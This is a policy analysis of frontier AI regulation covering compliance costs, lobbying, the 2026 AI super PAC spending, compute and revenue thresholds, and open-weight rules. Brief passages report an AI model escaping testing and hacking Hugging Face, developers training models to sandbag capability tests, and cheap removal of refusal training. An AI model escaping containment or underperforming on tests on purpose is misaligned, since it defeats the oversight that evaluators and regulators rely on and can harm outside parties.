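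The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of broader duties on general-purpose models under the European Parliament's version of the AI Act, the most demanding then under discussion. For models trained with between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, it put the cost at 0.07 to 1.34 percent of the total investment in the model, or $70,000 to $1.34 million for a $100 million model. The Future Society called such costs negligible. It was urging negotiators to adopt stricter rules, so it had a reason to want a low figure, though it described its assumptions as very conservative. Even if the true cost were five times the highest estimate, it would be under 7 percent of the investment.

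Estimates for smaller companies are higher and more disputed. The AI Act also places duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, whether the firm is small or large. DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* reports the best-known estimate, from a 2021 study for the Commission, that compliance would cost 17% of total investment in AI. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, then warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for a single high-risk product.

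CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank that had helped write the Commission's study, replied that the Center had misread the study. The disputed cost was for a quality management system, a documented set of procedures for designing and checking a product. CEPS had estimated that setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000 and maintaining it would cost €71,400 a year, and only a company without such a system would pay the full amount. The top of that range plus one year of maintenance comes to €401,400, so the Center had apparently used the worst case.

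The two sides used different baselines. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left the cost of quality management systems out of their impact assessment because they thought most companies making AI already had one. The Center's analyst, Ben Mueller, included it. The staff's assumption fits an established manufacturer of medical devices much better than an eight-person startup. For a startup with €1 million in annual revenue, setting up the system would cost 19 to 33 percent of that revenue. Better cost accounting could not have settled the argument, which Mueller said ultimately depended on what fraction of AI systems the EU would classify as high-risk.

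Later figures have not narrowed the range much. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* puts the Act's total cost in its headline and cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association, an industry group, for an annual cost of €300,000, with more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. The €31 billion total is of little use to a drafter because it doesn't show which companies would pay it. Intellera (2022) warned that high compliance costs could easily cripple small European firms, but its calculations built on the Commission's study, so they don't independently confirm it.

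These figures for small firms all concern rules that apply to them directly. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) discusses requiring only frontier developers to produce a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The paper argues that a higher compliance cost is easier to justify when the duty is limited to a few well-resourced companies. That is convincing for salaries and audits, but it doesn't address the costs that those companies pass on by delaying or withdrawing a model.

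### What happened after the GDPR

Economists have had years to measure the effects of the GDPR, whereas most estimates for AI rules are forecasts. Research has found that the GDPR cut technology firms' profits but not their sales, and that it hurt smaller firms more. This is about what one would expect from a largely fixed cost.

The GDPR's effect on the supply of apps was larger. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law led about a third of the apps to leave and the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using an economic model, they estimated that the law would reduce app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

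The fall in new apps matters more than the exits. Many of the apps that left probably had few users, but nobody can tell in advance which new app will succeed, so halving the number of attempts removes some future successes. The developers who would have made those apps are Olson's never-founded startups, and a drafter who surveys only existing companies about compliance will miss them.

A rule that covers only frontier models would place no duties on app developers. The nearest equivalent to the GDPR's effect on them would occur if a frontier developer made its customers do part of the compliance work, for example by requiring every small business to document how it uses a model. A drafter can ask the large developers whether they plan to do this, and can prohibit it.

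### Testing an objection

Four questions help separate an objection to a bill's wording from an objection to having any bill. Does the text cover the objector? Can anyone estimate the cost? Which amendment would remove that cost? Would the objector stop opposing the bill if it were amended that way?

CCIA's comments on the 2024 reporting rule do well on the first three. Its members include some of the largest AI developers, so the rule would have covered companies it represents. The official estimate gives a starting point for the cost. CCIA also asked for specific changes, which were reports once or twice a year instead of every quarter and 60 days to answer follow-up questions. If officials had made both changes and CCIA had still objected, that would have shown that the schedule was not its main concern.

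ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) is harder to assess. ITIF, a think tank generally wary of technology regulation, argued that the same rule could burden open-source projects disproportionately. With about 15 companies covered, most of those projects would have had nothing to report. ITIF did identify a real drafting problem. An open-source project often has no clear owner, so it may be unclear who has to report. An amendment naming a responsible party would fix that. But ITIF also wanted to replace the compute threshold with one based on performance, which might require reports from some open-source developers the proposed rule didn't cover.

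The fourth check gave a clear result in California, where Anthropic moved from conditional opposition to cautious support after the amendments and Lofgren remained opposed. The result is usually less clear, because a drafter can't be sure how an objector will respond to an amendment until she makes it, but she can ask for a written answer beforehand. A company that has committed itself in writing, as Anthropic largely did in July 2024, would find it embarrassing to change its position later.

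All four checks can mislead. The first is unfair to anyone who would suffer indirectly, such as a researcher who needs open weights. The second gives too much weight to costs that appear in accounts. The GDPR had a large effect on new apps, even though nobody can estimate the value of an app that was never built. The fourth can make a principled opponent look insincere, because someone who thinks the science is too immature for any law has no reason to change her mind when a filing deadline moves.

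Companies may also reasonably oppose a bill whose text doesn't cover them, because they fear that it will expand. Suppose the $10 million startup in the earlier example is exempt, but thinks there is a 5 percent chance in any year that the $2 million duty will apply to it. Its expected cost is $100,000 a year, or 1 percent of revenue. That is two and a half times the share of revenue that the rule costs the $500 million firm it covers today.

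A drafter can respond by making expansion harder, for instance by requiring the legislature to vote again before the law covers smaller companies. But officials then can't react quickly if a small model turns out to be dangerous. If the startup's investors still object after such a change, fear of expansion was probably not their main reason.

### How companies influence policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews about regulatory capture with American and European AI policy experts in early 2024. The experts included congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, but the researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The paper defines capture as a policy that goes against the public interest because of industry influence, so a company that persuades a legislator to fix a bad clause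 has influenced policy without capturing it.

The experts mainly feared that industry would obtain weak rules or none, though most did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. They mentioned agenda-setting in 15 of the interviews, more than any other channel of influence. For example, a company might persuade officials to treat safety and innovation as opposites, or to discuss only the harms it wants discussed. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence on academia in 10, and campaign donations in only four.

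The experts said that large companies can steer trade associations, which then present a position as the industry's consensus. One interviewee thought this apparent consensus was the most powerful channel of all, because governments tend to defer to it. So when an association claims a bill will hurt small developers, a drafter making a cost map should ask some small developers separately. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85 percent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, so small developers may not come forward unprompted.

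Official consultations are more open. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract every source cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from governments, universities, civil-society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as comments from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. These results are unexpected under one theory of capture, which predicts that companies will overwhelm officials with technical material.

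Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone give companies control of the information officials receive, and they note that companies also reach officials through lobbying and congressional testimony. Their citation counts miss some useful evidence about costs, such as a company's description of its own compliance budget. Still, the counts suggest that a drafter may wait a long time for businesses to support their claims, and should ask them specific questions, such as how many employees a duty would occupy.

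In the study, trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did. Drafters may therefore learn more from associations about whether a clause is ambiguous, and more from companies about how an engineering team would comply.

### Whether large labs back rules that burden their rivals

The suspicion that large AI companies support regulation to keep competitors out applies Stigler's theory. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees, a former congressional staffer, explained how this could work without any new barrier to entry. A company asks the government to make its existing practices compulsory, so it has nothing more to spend while its competitors have to catch up.

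The motive is clearest for open-weight restrictions, because a lab that never releases its weights loses nothing when the government restricts releases. Masnick (2026), a longstanding critic of technology regulation, notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did not at first sign the July 2026 letter that Nvidia organized in defense of open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed within days, after their absence became news. Anthropic, which had never released an open-weight model, did not sign. It said it opposed a ban, but Masnick accuses it of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good.

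The evidence for the broader claim is weak. Only three of the 17 interviews mentioned companies using AI policy against competitors. One expert thought that entry barriers were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars, and another said that developers weren't yet seeking protection because they had not commercialised their products. The second reason is out of date, because American labs now have a commercial lead that Chinese models threaten. But Ball, who is critical of centralised regulation, notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades and have more often turned existing rules to their advantage. He also expects pressure from lawyers, schools, hospitals and media companies, because AI threatens them and they might all want a regulator to slow it down.

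Large labs also disagree with one another. In 2026, OpenAI's president and Anthropic funded rival election campaigns. Dickinson predicts that companies like Google and Facebook will shape the rules meant to constrain them, and they may well do so. But so far, most have used their influence to get lighter rules for themselves. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, for example, even though they could have afforded to comply far more easily than a startup could.

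The cost map helps show how much weight to give a company's support for a duty. If the company would also have to pay for the duty, as with an annual audit, its support is some evidence that the duty is tolerable. If the duty would cost only its rivals, its support is worth very little, and the drafter needs independent evidence of the danger. The rule might still be right, because a closed lab could be correct about the risk of releasing weights even if it stands to profit from saying so.

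### The 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates, fought over AI policy in 2026 (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The founders of a16z, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Public First received $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and more than $2 million together from employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

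AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. According to Fortune (2026), groups favouring stronger safety rules had spent nearly $28 million by late June, while groups wanting less regulation had spent $22 million.

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million for him, and Arizona Capitol Times (2026) puts the total from three AI-focused committees at nearly $19 million. Bores came a close second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and was not an opponent of the RAISE Act.

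The two networks' high win rates in the primaries mean little, because both put a lot of their money into safe seats. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu republished figures showing that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, as had every candidate backed by Public First's affiliate except Bores. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how much safe seats can inflate a win rate, using the cryptocurrency industry's main network, which follows the same approach. That network's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

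Both AI networks did poorly in November. Leading the Future's committees spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, on Darline Graham's Senate campaign in South Carolina, and she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Public First spent $960,000 on a Republican in Alabama who won his primary but lost the general election. The same network spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman in Colorado, who also lost. Most Republicans backed by either network lost in a year when Democrats won control of Congress, so the results probably reflect voters' views of the parties more than their views of AI regulation.

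Election results can't show whether the money changed any bills. White argues that the cryptocurrency committees get much of their power from legislators' fear of them, and that their losses have weakened that power. The same reasoning applies to AI. A state legislator considering sponsoring a safety bill now knows that an industry network spent $8 million against someone who did, and that other donors spent about twice as much to defend him. Whether that discourages her will depend on how confident she is that such donors would defend her too.

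### Public support and support from officials

On the day of the 2026 midterms, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, Stan reports. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats to win. These votes are better evidence of public concern about AI than a poll in one respect, because people were deciding something real. But someone who votes against a data centre may be thinking about effects of AI that she can already see, such as electricity bills or noise. She may have no opinion on whether the government should test frontier models before release.

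Polls on safety bills often describe a bill's protections but none of its costs, so they measure how much people want safety when it costs them nothing. That omission, or the way the question described the bill, may have inflated the 77 percent support for SB 1047 in its sponsor's poll.

A drafter can correct for this with a simple survey experiment. One randomly chosen group reads a neutral description of the bill. A second group reads the same description plus a realistic cost from the cost map, such as a three-month delay for some new AI products. The difference in support between the groups is the effect of mentioning the cost. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 4 percentage points, so the survey could detect a fall from 75 to 60 percent but not one from 75 to 73. A third group could also read the opponents' best argument, since voters will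 soon hear it.

Even a careful survey measures only public opinion, and officials hear from a different set of people. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that elected officials more or less have to meet lobbyists, because refusing would look like a snub. Another recalled that when a16z announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates who shared its views, many officials took it as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. That was well before Leading the Future existed. A bill can therefore have the support of most voters and still lack the votes in committee, so the drafter should count the two separately. For each official whose vote she needs, she can go back to the groups in the last column of the cost map and find out which ones that official listens to.

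## Deciding which developers are covered

Most frontier AI laws use training compute to define which developers they cover, so drafters need to know how people estimate it and how reliable those estimates are.

### Estimating training compute

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. (Parameters are another name for weights.) In training, the computer performs about four more operations per parameter to work out how each one should change. Total training compute is therefore roughly

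C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. One trillion parameters and 16.7 trillion tokens give

6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26 FLOP.

A model with 100 billion parameters and the same training text needs a tenth as much, or 10^25 FLOP.

If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 FLOP costs about $139 million and 10^25 costs about $14 million. Very few startups could spend $139 million on one model, but a well-funded one could spend $14 million.

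Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the compute needed to train them. For these models, N is the number of active parameters. If a trillion-parameter model uses a tenth of its parameters for each token, training it on 16.7 trillion tokens takes 10^25 FLOP. An estimate based on its total size would be ten times too high.

Fine-tuning usually adds very little compute. Adapting a 100-billion-parameter model with a billion tokens of company documents takes about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a hundredth of a percent of the original training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from its successes, can add far more. A lab that uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for initial training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning reaches a total of 1.1 × 10^26, which exceeds a 10^26 threshold only if the law counts both stages. California and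 New York count both, so later training can put a model above the threshold, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley.

A law that counts later training must also specify whose compute counts. Suppose a startup fine-tunes an open-weight model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The resulting model is above the 10^26 threshold, but the startup is probably not a frontier developer under California's definition. That definition, which the California Department of Technology reproduces, requires that the developer itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold. This protects people who modify other companies' models much more clearly than SB 1047 did. It may also leave a gap, because if two companies each contributed 6 × 10^25 FLOP to one model, neither would have reached the threshold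 alone.

### What each law covers

| Law | Models | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Foundation models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later training | Frontier developer: anyone who trains such a model. Large frontier developer: one whose revenue, with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year |
| New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 | More than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million of compute, or any model distilled from such a model | Those that spent more than $5 million on one frontier model and more than $100 million in total |
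| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 (in force from January 2027) | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, but with an exemption for universities |
| Great American AI Act (federal discussion draft, 2026) | More than 10^26 FLOP | Frontier developer: revenue above $50 million. Large frontier developer: much as in the state laws |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, by presumption | Any provider of such a model, whatever its size |

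A foundation model is trained on broad data, and people can adapt it to many tasks. In California and New York, all frontier developers must publish a short report on each new model and report serious incidents, but only large ones must also publish a safety framework.

SB 53 gained its revenue test late. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a limit of $100 million, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". By September the limit was $500 million, and the bill had passed the Senate 37 to 0. An exemption for small companies does not help CCIA's largest members, and the committee (2025) still listed CCIA, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet as opposed unless amended, though it warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

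New York's amendment narrowed the law for some companies and widened it for others. A company with $300 million in revenue that spends $150 million training a model above 10^26 FLOP would have had the full duties under the original act, but has only the lighter set under the amended one. A company with $2 billion in revenue that trains a similar model for $90 million would have escaped the original act because the model cost too little, but now has the full duties. The amendment also removed the clause on distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one). Davis Polk (2026), another law firm, confirms that the compute threshold and the revenue limit now match California's.

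The amended act exempts Empire AI, a public-private research consortium, and accredited New York universities doing academic research. SB 53 has no such exemption. The difference probably matters more politically than financially, since a university would have to spend something like $139 million on one training run before it had any duties. But an exemption addresses Li's worry about better-funded academic models with almost no loss of safety.

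The Great American AI Act, from House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would go further than the state laws in sparing small companies. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the state laws apply a revenue test only to large frontier developers. Under the federal draft, a company with less than $50 million in revenue would have no frontier-developer duties, however powerful its model.

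The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. But the provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The act's preamble also counts the compute a developer uses to generate artificial training data, which the American definitions don't mention.

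### The dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

Anthropic's draft federal bill of October 2026 set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, responded that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes part of his post. On November 30, he added that well-funded labs could absorb the costs more easily than small developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the compute of leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

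Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer described the frontier very differently, disclosing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

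So most of the models that Anthropic, a leading lab, released that year fell below the 10^26 threshold in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Anthropic is still a covered developer if any of its models exceeded the threshold, and some probably did. But it would not have to produce a model report for the models below it. A lab whose models all stayed below the threshold would have no duties under either law, even with $50 billion in revenue.

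Sacks was right, as Ball had been, that a fixed threshold covers more small companies over time. If the price of computing falls by 30 percent a year, a $14 million training run will cost about $5 million in three years. But "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration, because most AI startups build on other companies' models rather than train a large one from scratch. The bill may also exempt small companies. In August, Fortune (2026) quoted Amodei as saying that many of the rules Anthropic had favoured exempted companies below a certain level of revenue or spending. If the draft does the same, a small startup could cross the 10^25 threshold without taking on any duties.

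The case for a low threshold is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the compute required falls roughly sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. To keep covering models with today's abilities, a legislator would have to lower the threshold every year, and within two years it would reach companies that spend $4 million on training. The estimate comes from general benchmarks, so the rate for dangerous abilities could be slower or faster.

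There is a decent argument for covering only the models currently at the frontier, even after cheaper models gain the same abilities. If Ball is right that new dangers appear first in frontier models, governments and security teams have a year or two to prepare before cheaper models catch up. The argument is fairly strong for cyberattacks, where defenders can use the early models to find and repair flaws. It is weaker for biological weapons, because human biology can't be fixed the way software can.

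Kaplan's disclosure is a problem even for a law meant to cover only frontier models, since some of the models below 10^26 FLOP were at the frontier. It also shows how poorly outsiders can measure compute. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of training runs, explained why he had lowered his guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. He had assumed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter, which comes to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He now thinks 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter are more likely, which comes to about 7 × 10^25. California's threshold lies between the two estimates.

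A developer can avoid a compute threshold in several ways. It can stop training just below the threshold. It can train a very large model, keep it internal, and distil it into a smaller one for release. It can also use fewer but more precise operations, because the American definitions count every operation equally, whether it uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. None of this requires dishonesty, and much of it is good engineering that a lab might do anyway.

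### Cost, revenue, capability and research spending

California's statute contains useful criteria for comparing the alternatives. When the state reviews its definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. A test based on compute does well on the first two criteria but not on the third.

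**Training cost** is easier to explain to a small company, which knows whether it has $100 million to spend on training. But as computing gets cheaper, a fixed cost limit exempts larger training runs. If prices halved, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million in the earlier example, and a bill that required both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million would cover only models above 1.4 × 10^26. Meanwhile, efficiency gains would make models below that threshold more dangerous. Companies can also choose what to charge themselves for using their own chips, which is why SB 1047 used market prices for cloud computing.

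**Revenue** spares startups more reliably than any other measure, and accountants already audit it. Companies can't easily avoid the test by splitting up, because SB 53 counts their affiliates' revenue too. But revenue has little to do with danger, and the test misses rich companies that sell nothing, such as Safe Superintelligence, which was founded in 2024 and raised about $3 billion before it had a product. The test also lags because it uses the previous year's revenue. A company whose revenue rises from $200 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until 2028.

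**Measured capability** is the test closest to what the law is meant to regulate. It would exempt a huge model that only forecasts the weather, and it could cover the small, specialised models that worried Newsom. Its weakness is that a developer can't test a model before training it. SB 1047's early versions had this problem because they called for developers to rule out hazardous capabilities in advance. A small company might not learn that it had legal duties until its finished model scored higher than expected.

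Capability tests also give developers a reason to be careless if they run the tests themselves. Finding a dangerous ability brings new duties, which a company can avoid by barely looking and honestly reporting that it found nothing. A developer could even train its model to do badly on the test while keeping the ability recoverable. The remedy is to have someone else run the tests, which costs more and gives that person access to the model.

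Pretraining loss, a capability measure based on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, avoids part of the timing problem because researchers can forecast it before training starts. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs adopt limits based partly on loss and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. If a law used loss alone, a lab could use reinforcement learning to make its models much more capable without approaching the limit.

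A law can use **company-wide research spending**, rather than features of a particular model, to decide which developers it covers. Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this approach in a 2025 paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. A law might cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and apply its duties to the company's most capable models, however they were trained. This spares nearly all startups and universities. A company could not escape the law by stopping a training run early or distilling a large model.

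Kaplan's figures make this approach more attractive than it was in 2025. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which come from a company's whole research programme and may not affect how much compute any one model uses. He also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which suggests that a company's total research compute is still a good sign of what it can build.

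Company-based rules can also cover risks that arise before release. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after its models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). SB 53 already requires large developers to assess the risks of using frontier models internally, but a company-based rule can apply before any particular experiment reaches 10^26 operations.

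The obvious ways to evade a spending rule are to relabel research as product development or to buy it from a contractor. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe an audit that would make this harder by requiring each company to log every computing job, with its chip-hours and purpose, and publish the share of its compute that goes to improving capabilities. They acknowledge that companies could cheat the basic version, but think additional checks could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to mislead the auditors. A scope rule needs less precision than the slowdown they designed the audit to verify, because it only has to establish whether a company is above a threshold, and a 6 percent error would rarely change that.

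Rules that cover developers based on their spending miss a small developer who achieves something dangerous cheaply. They can also cover companies they weren't meant to, such as a carmaker that spends $1 billion on self-driving software. Drafters can exclude the carmaker by counting only spending on general-purpose model research, but then they have to define that research.

### Combining the tests

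A drafter can check a definition by applying it to a few invented companies before opponents do. Consider four:

- a startup with $10 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP
- an established lab with $10 billion in revenue, $8 billion in research spending and a best model at 8 × 10^25
- a lab with no products, $2 billion in research spending and a model at 3 × 10^26
- a copycat with $5 million in revenue that distils a dangerous model using 10^24

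| Rule | Startup | Established lab | Lab with no products | Copycat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| 10^26 FLOP and $500 million revenue | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 10^25 FLOP and $500 million revenue | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 10^25 FLOP and either $500 million revenue or $1 billion research spending | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

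The second rule triggers the full duties in California and New York. It covers none of the four, although the lab with no products would have the lighter duties. Lowering the rule's compute threshold to 10^25 would cover the established lab but not the startup. This would address most of what Sacks said about small companies and cover the kind of model Kaplan described. Adding research spending as an alternative to revenue would cover the lab with no products. Anthropic suggested something similar in July 2025, with limits of around $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research and capital spending.

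No rule in the table covers the copycat. Covering it would take a capability test or a much lower compute threshold, and either would bring back the costs to startups that the other tests were meant to remove. A drafter could limit those costs by asking very little of small developers, for example only that they report serious incidents. She could also require the large labs to watch for customers trying to copy their models, though that means more monitoring of customers.

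### Keeping the definition current

Whichever test a legislature chooses, the numbers in it will go out of date. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report as due by January 1, 2027. Only the legislature can adopt the changes. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer, but a later version dropped that power in response to opponents. The federal draft includes similar annual recommendations from 2028 and would let the Secretary of Commerce decide when a change to a model is substantial enough to count.

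Leaving the decision to legislators is slow. If a recommendation takes 18 months to become law and efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about 15 in that time. An agency with power to move the threshold within fixed limits, say between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, could act faster and still give small companies some certainty. SB 1047 gave an agency power to change its FLOP figures without such limits.

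People who agree that the definition needs updating can still disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), from the law firm Orrick, describes the annual review as protection against scope creep, as cheaper computing takes more models over 10^26. That is a reason to raise the threshold, while efficiency gains are a reason to lower it. The statute fits Orrick's concern better, because it requires the department to keep "frontier developer" limited to companies at the frontier. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the free-market Reason Foundation, also says the law's value depends on keeping the definition of the frontier current. A drafter can avoid years of argument by stating whether the threshold should follow the leading companies or a fixed level of danger.

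Updates will become more contentious if the duties grow, because companies that the law exempts today would have more reason to fear its expansion. In November 2026, California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

### How companies behave near a cut-off

The best evidence on hard size limits comes from France, where many labour rules, including the duty to set up a works council, begin when a company has 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found unusually many just below 50 employees, with a sharp drop at 50. They estimated that the rules cost firms above the limit the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour. Philippe Aghion,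 Antonin Bergeaud and Van Reenen later found, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), that the share of firms that innovate falls sharply just below the limit, as one would expect if some firms avoid growing.

Some of the firms that reported 49 employees may have had more. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues (2022) compared different records of firm size and concluded that many companies had under-reported their workforce. Compute thresholds could have the same problem, because a developer's own count of its compute is usually the only one available. Revenue is harder to misstate, since auditors and tax authorities also check it.

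How much a revenue limit distorts behaviour depends on what a company gives up by staying below it. If the duty costs $2 million a year, as in the earlier example, a company that keeps 20 percent of its revenue as profit would give up at most $10 million in revenue to avoid it. With a limit of $500 million, only companies that would otherwise earn between $500 million and $510 million have a reason to hold back. With a limit of $50 million, the affected range is $50 million to $60 million, which is a fifth of the limit itself. The federal draft's duties at $50 million are lighter than in this example, so the real effect would be smaller, but duties that start at a low revenue limit still need to be inexpensive.

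A compute threshold is different because a lab loses very little by staying just under it. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP is almost as capable as one trained with 10^26. If the duties are expensive, legislators should expect some labs to stay below the threshold, which is another reason to let a company's size trigger the main duties and to set the compute threshold well below the models that matter most.

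Drafters can also phase in duties instead of imposing them all as soon as a company crosses a threshold. SB 53 has two tiers, so a company takes on the reporting duties first and the safety framework only after its revenue passes $500 million. Under a 2019 French law, a company must exceed a size threshold for five years in a row before many of the duties apply. Five years is too long for AI, where a startup can become a leading lab in two, but a six-month grace period would give a growing company time to hire the people it needs to comply.

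## Rules on open-weight models and their cost to researchers and small developers

A well-drawn definition of covered developers exempts startups and universities from legal duties. But if a rule makes the companies that train large models stop publishing the weights, startups and universities can still lose the models they work with, as can everyone else who downloads them.

Open weights are hard to regulate because most safety duties assume that the developer still controls its model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, stays in the published weights, but anyone who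 has them can usually train it away. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, put the cost of stripping the safeguards from one leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

### Who depends on open weights

Researchers who study how models work internally need access to the weights. To find out what makes a model refuse a request, for example, a researcher records the activity inside it, changes part of that activity and checks whether the model still refuses. Ordinary paid access to a closed model doesn't allow this. UK AISI's transparency team uses open weights for some of its safety research, so a rule that ended open releases would also hinder work that safety advocates want.

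Startups adapt open models largely to save money. In a letter of July 22, 2026, 179 startups said that nearly half of the startups surveyed had built products directly on Chinese open-weight models (Huxiu, *美国科技行业联名反对封禁中国开放权重模型，称其已成基础设施*, 2026). The letter came from a group campaigning against a ban, so the share among all startups may be lower. Larger firms also build on Chinese models. Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX agreed to buy for $60 billion, built its Composer 2 model on the Chinese model Kimi, as Slashdot reported.

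The savings can be large. UK AISI calculated that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, cost $0.28 on hacking exercises that both solved every time. At those prices, a startup running 10,000 tasks a month would pay $125,000 for Opus and $2,800 for DeepSeek. The ratio will differ for other work, and the lower price doesn't help on harder tasks if the cheaper model fails at them.

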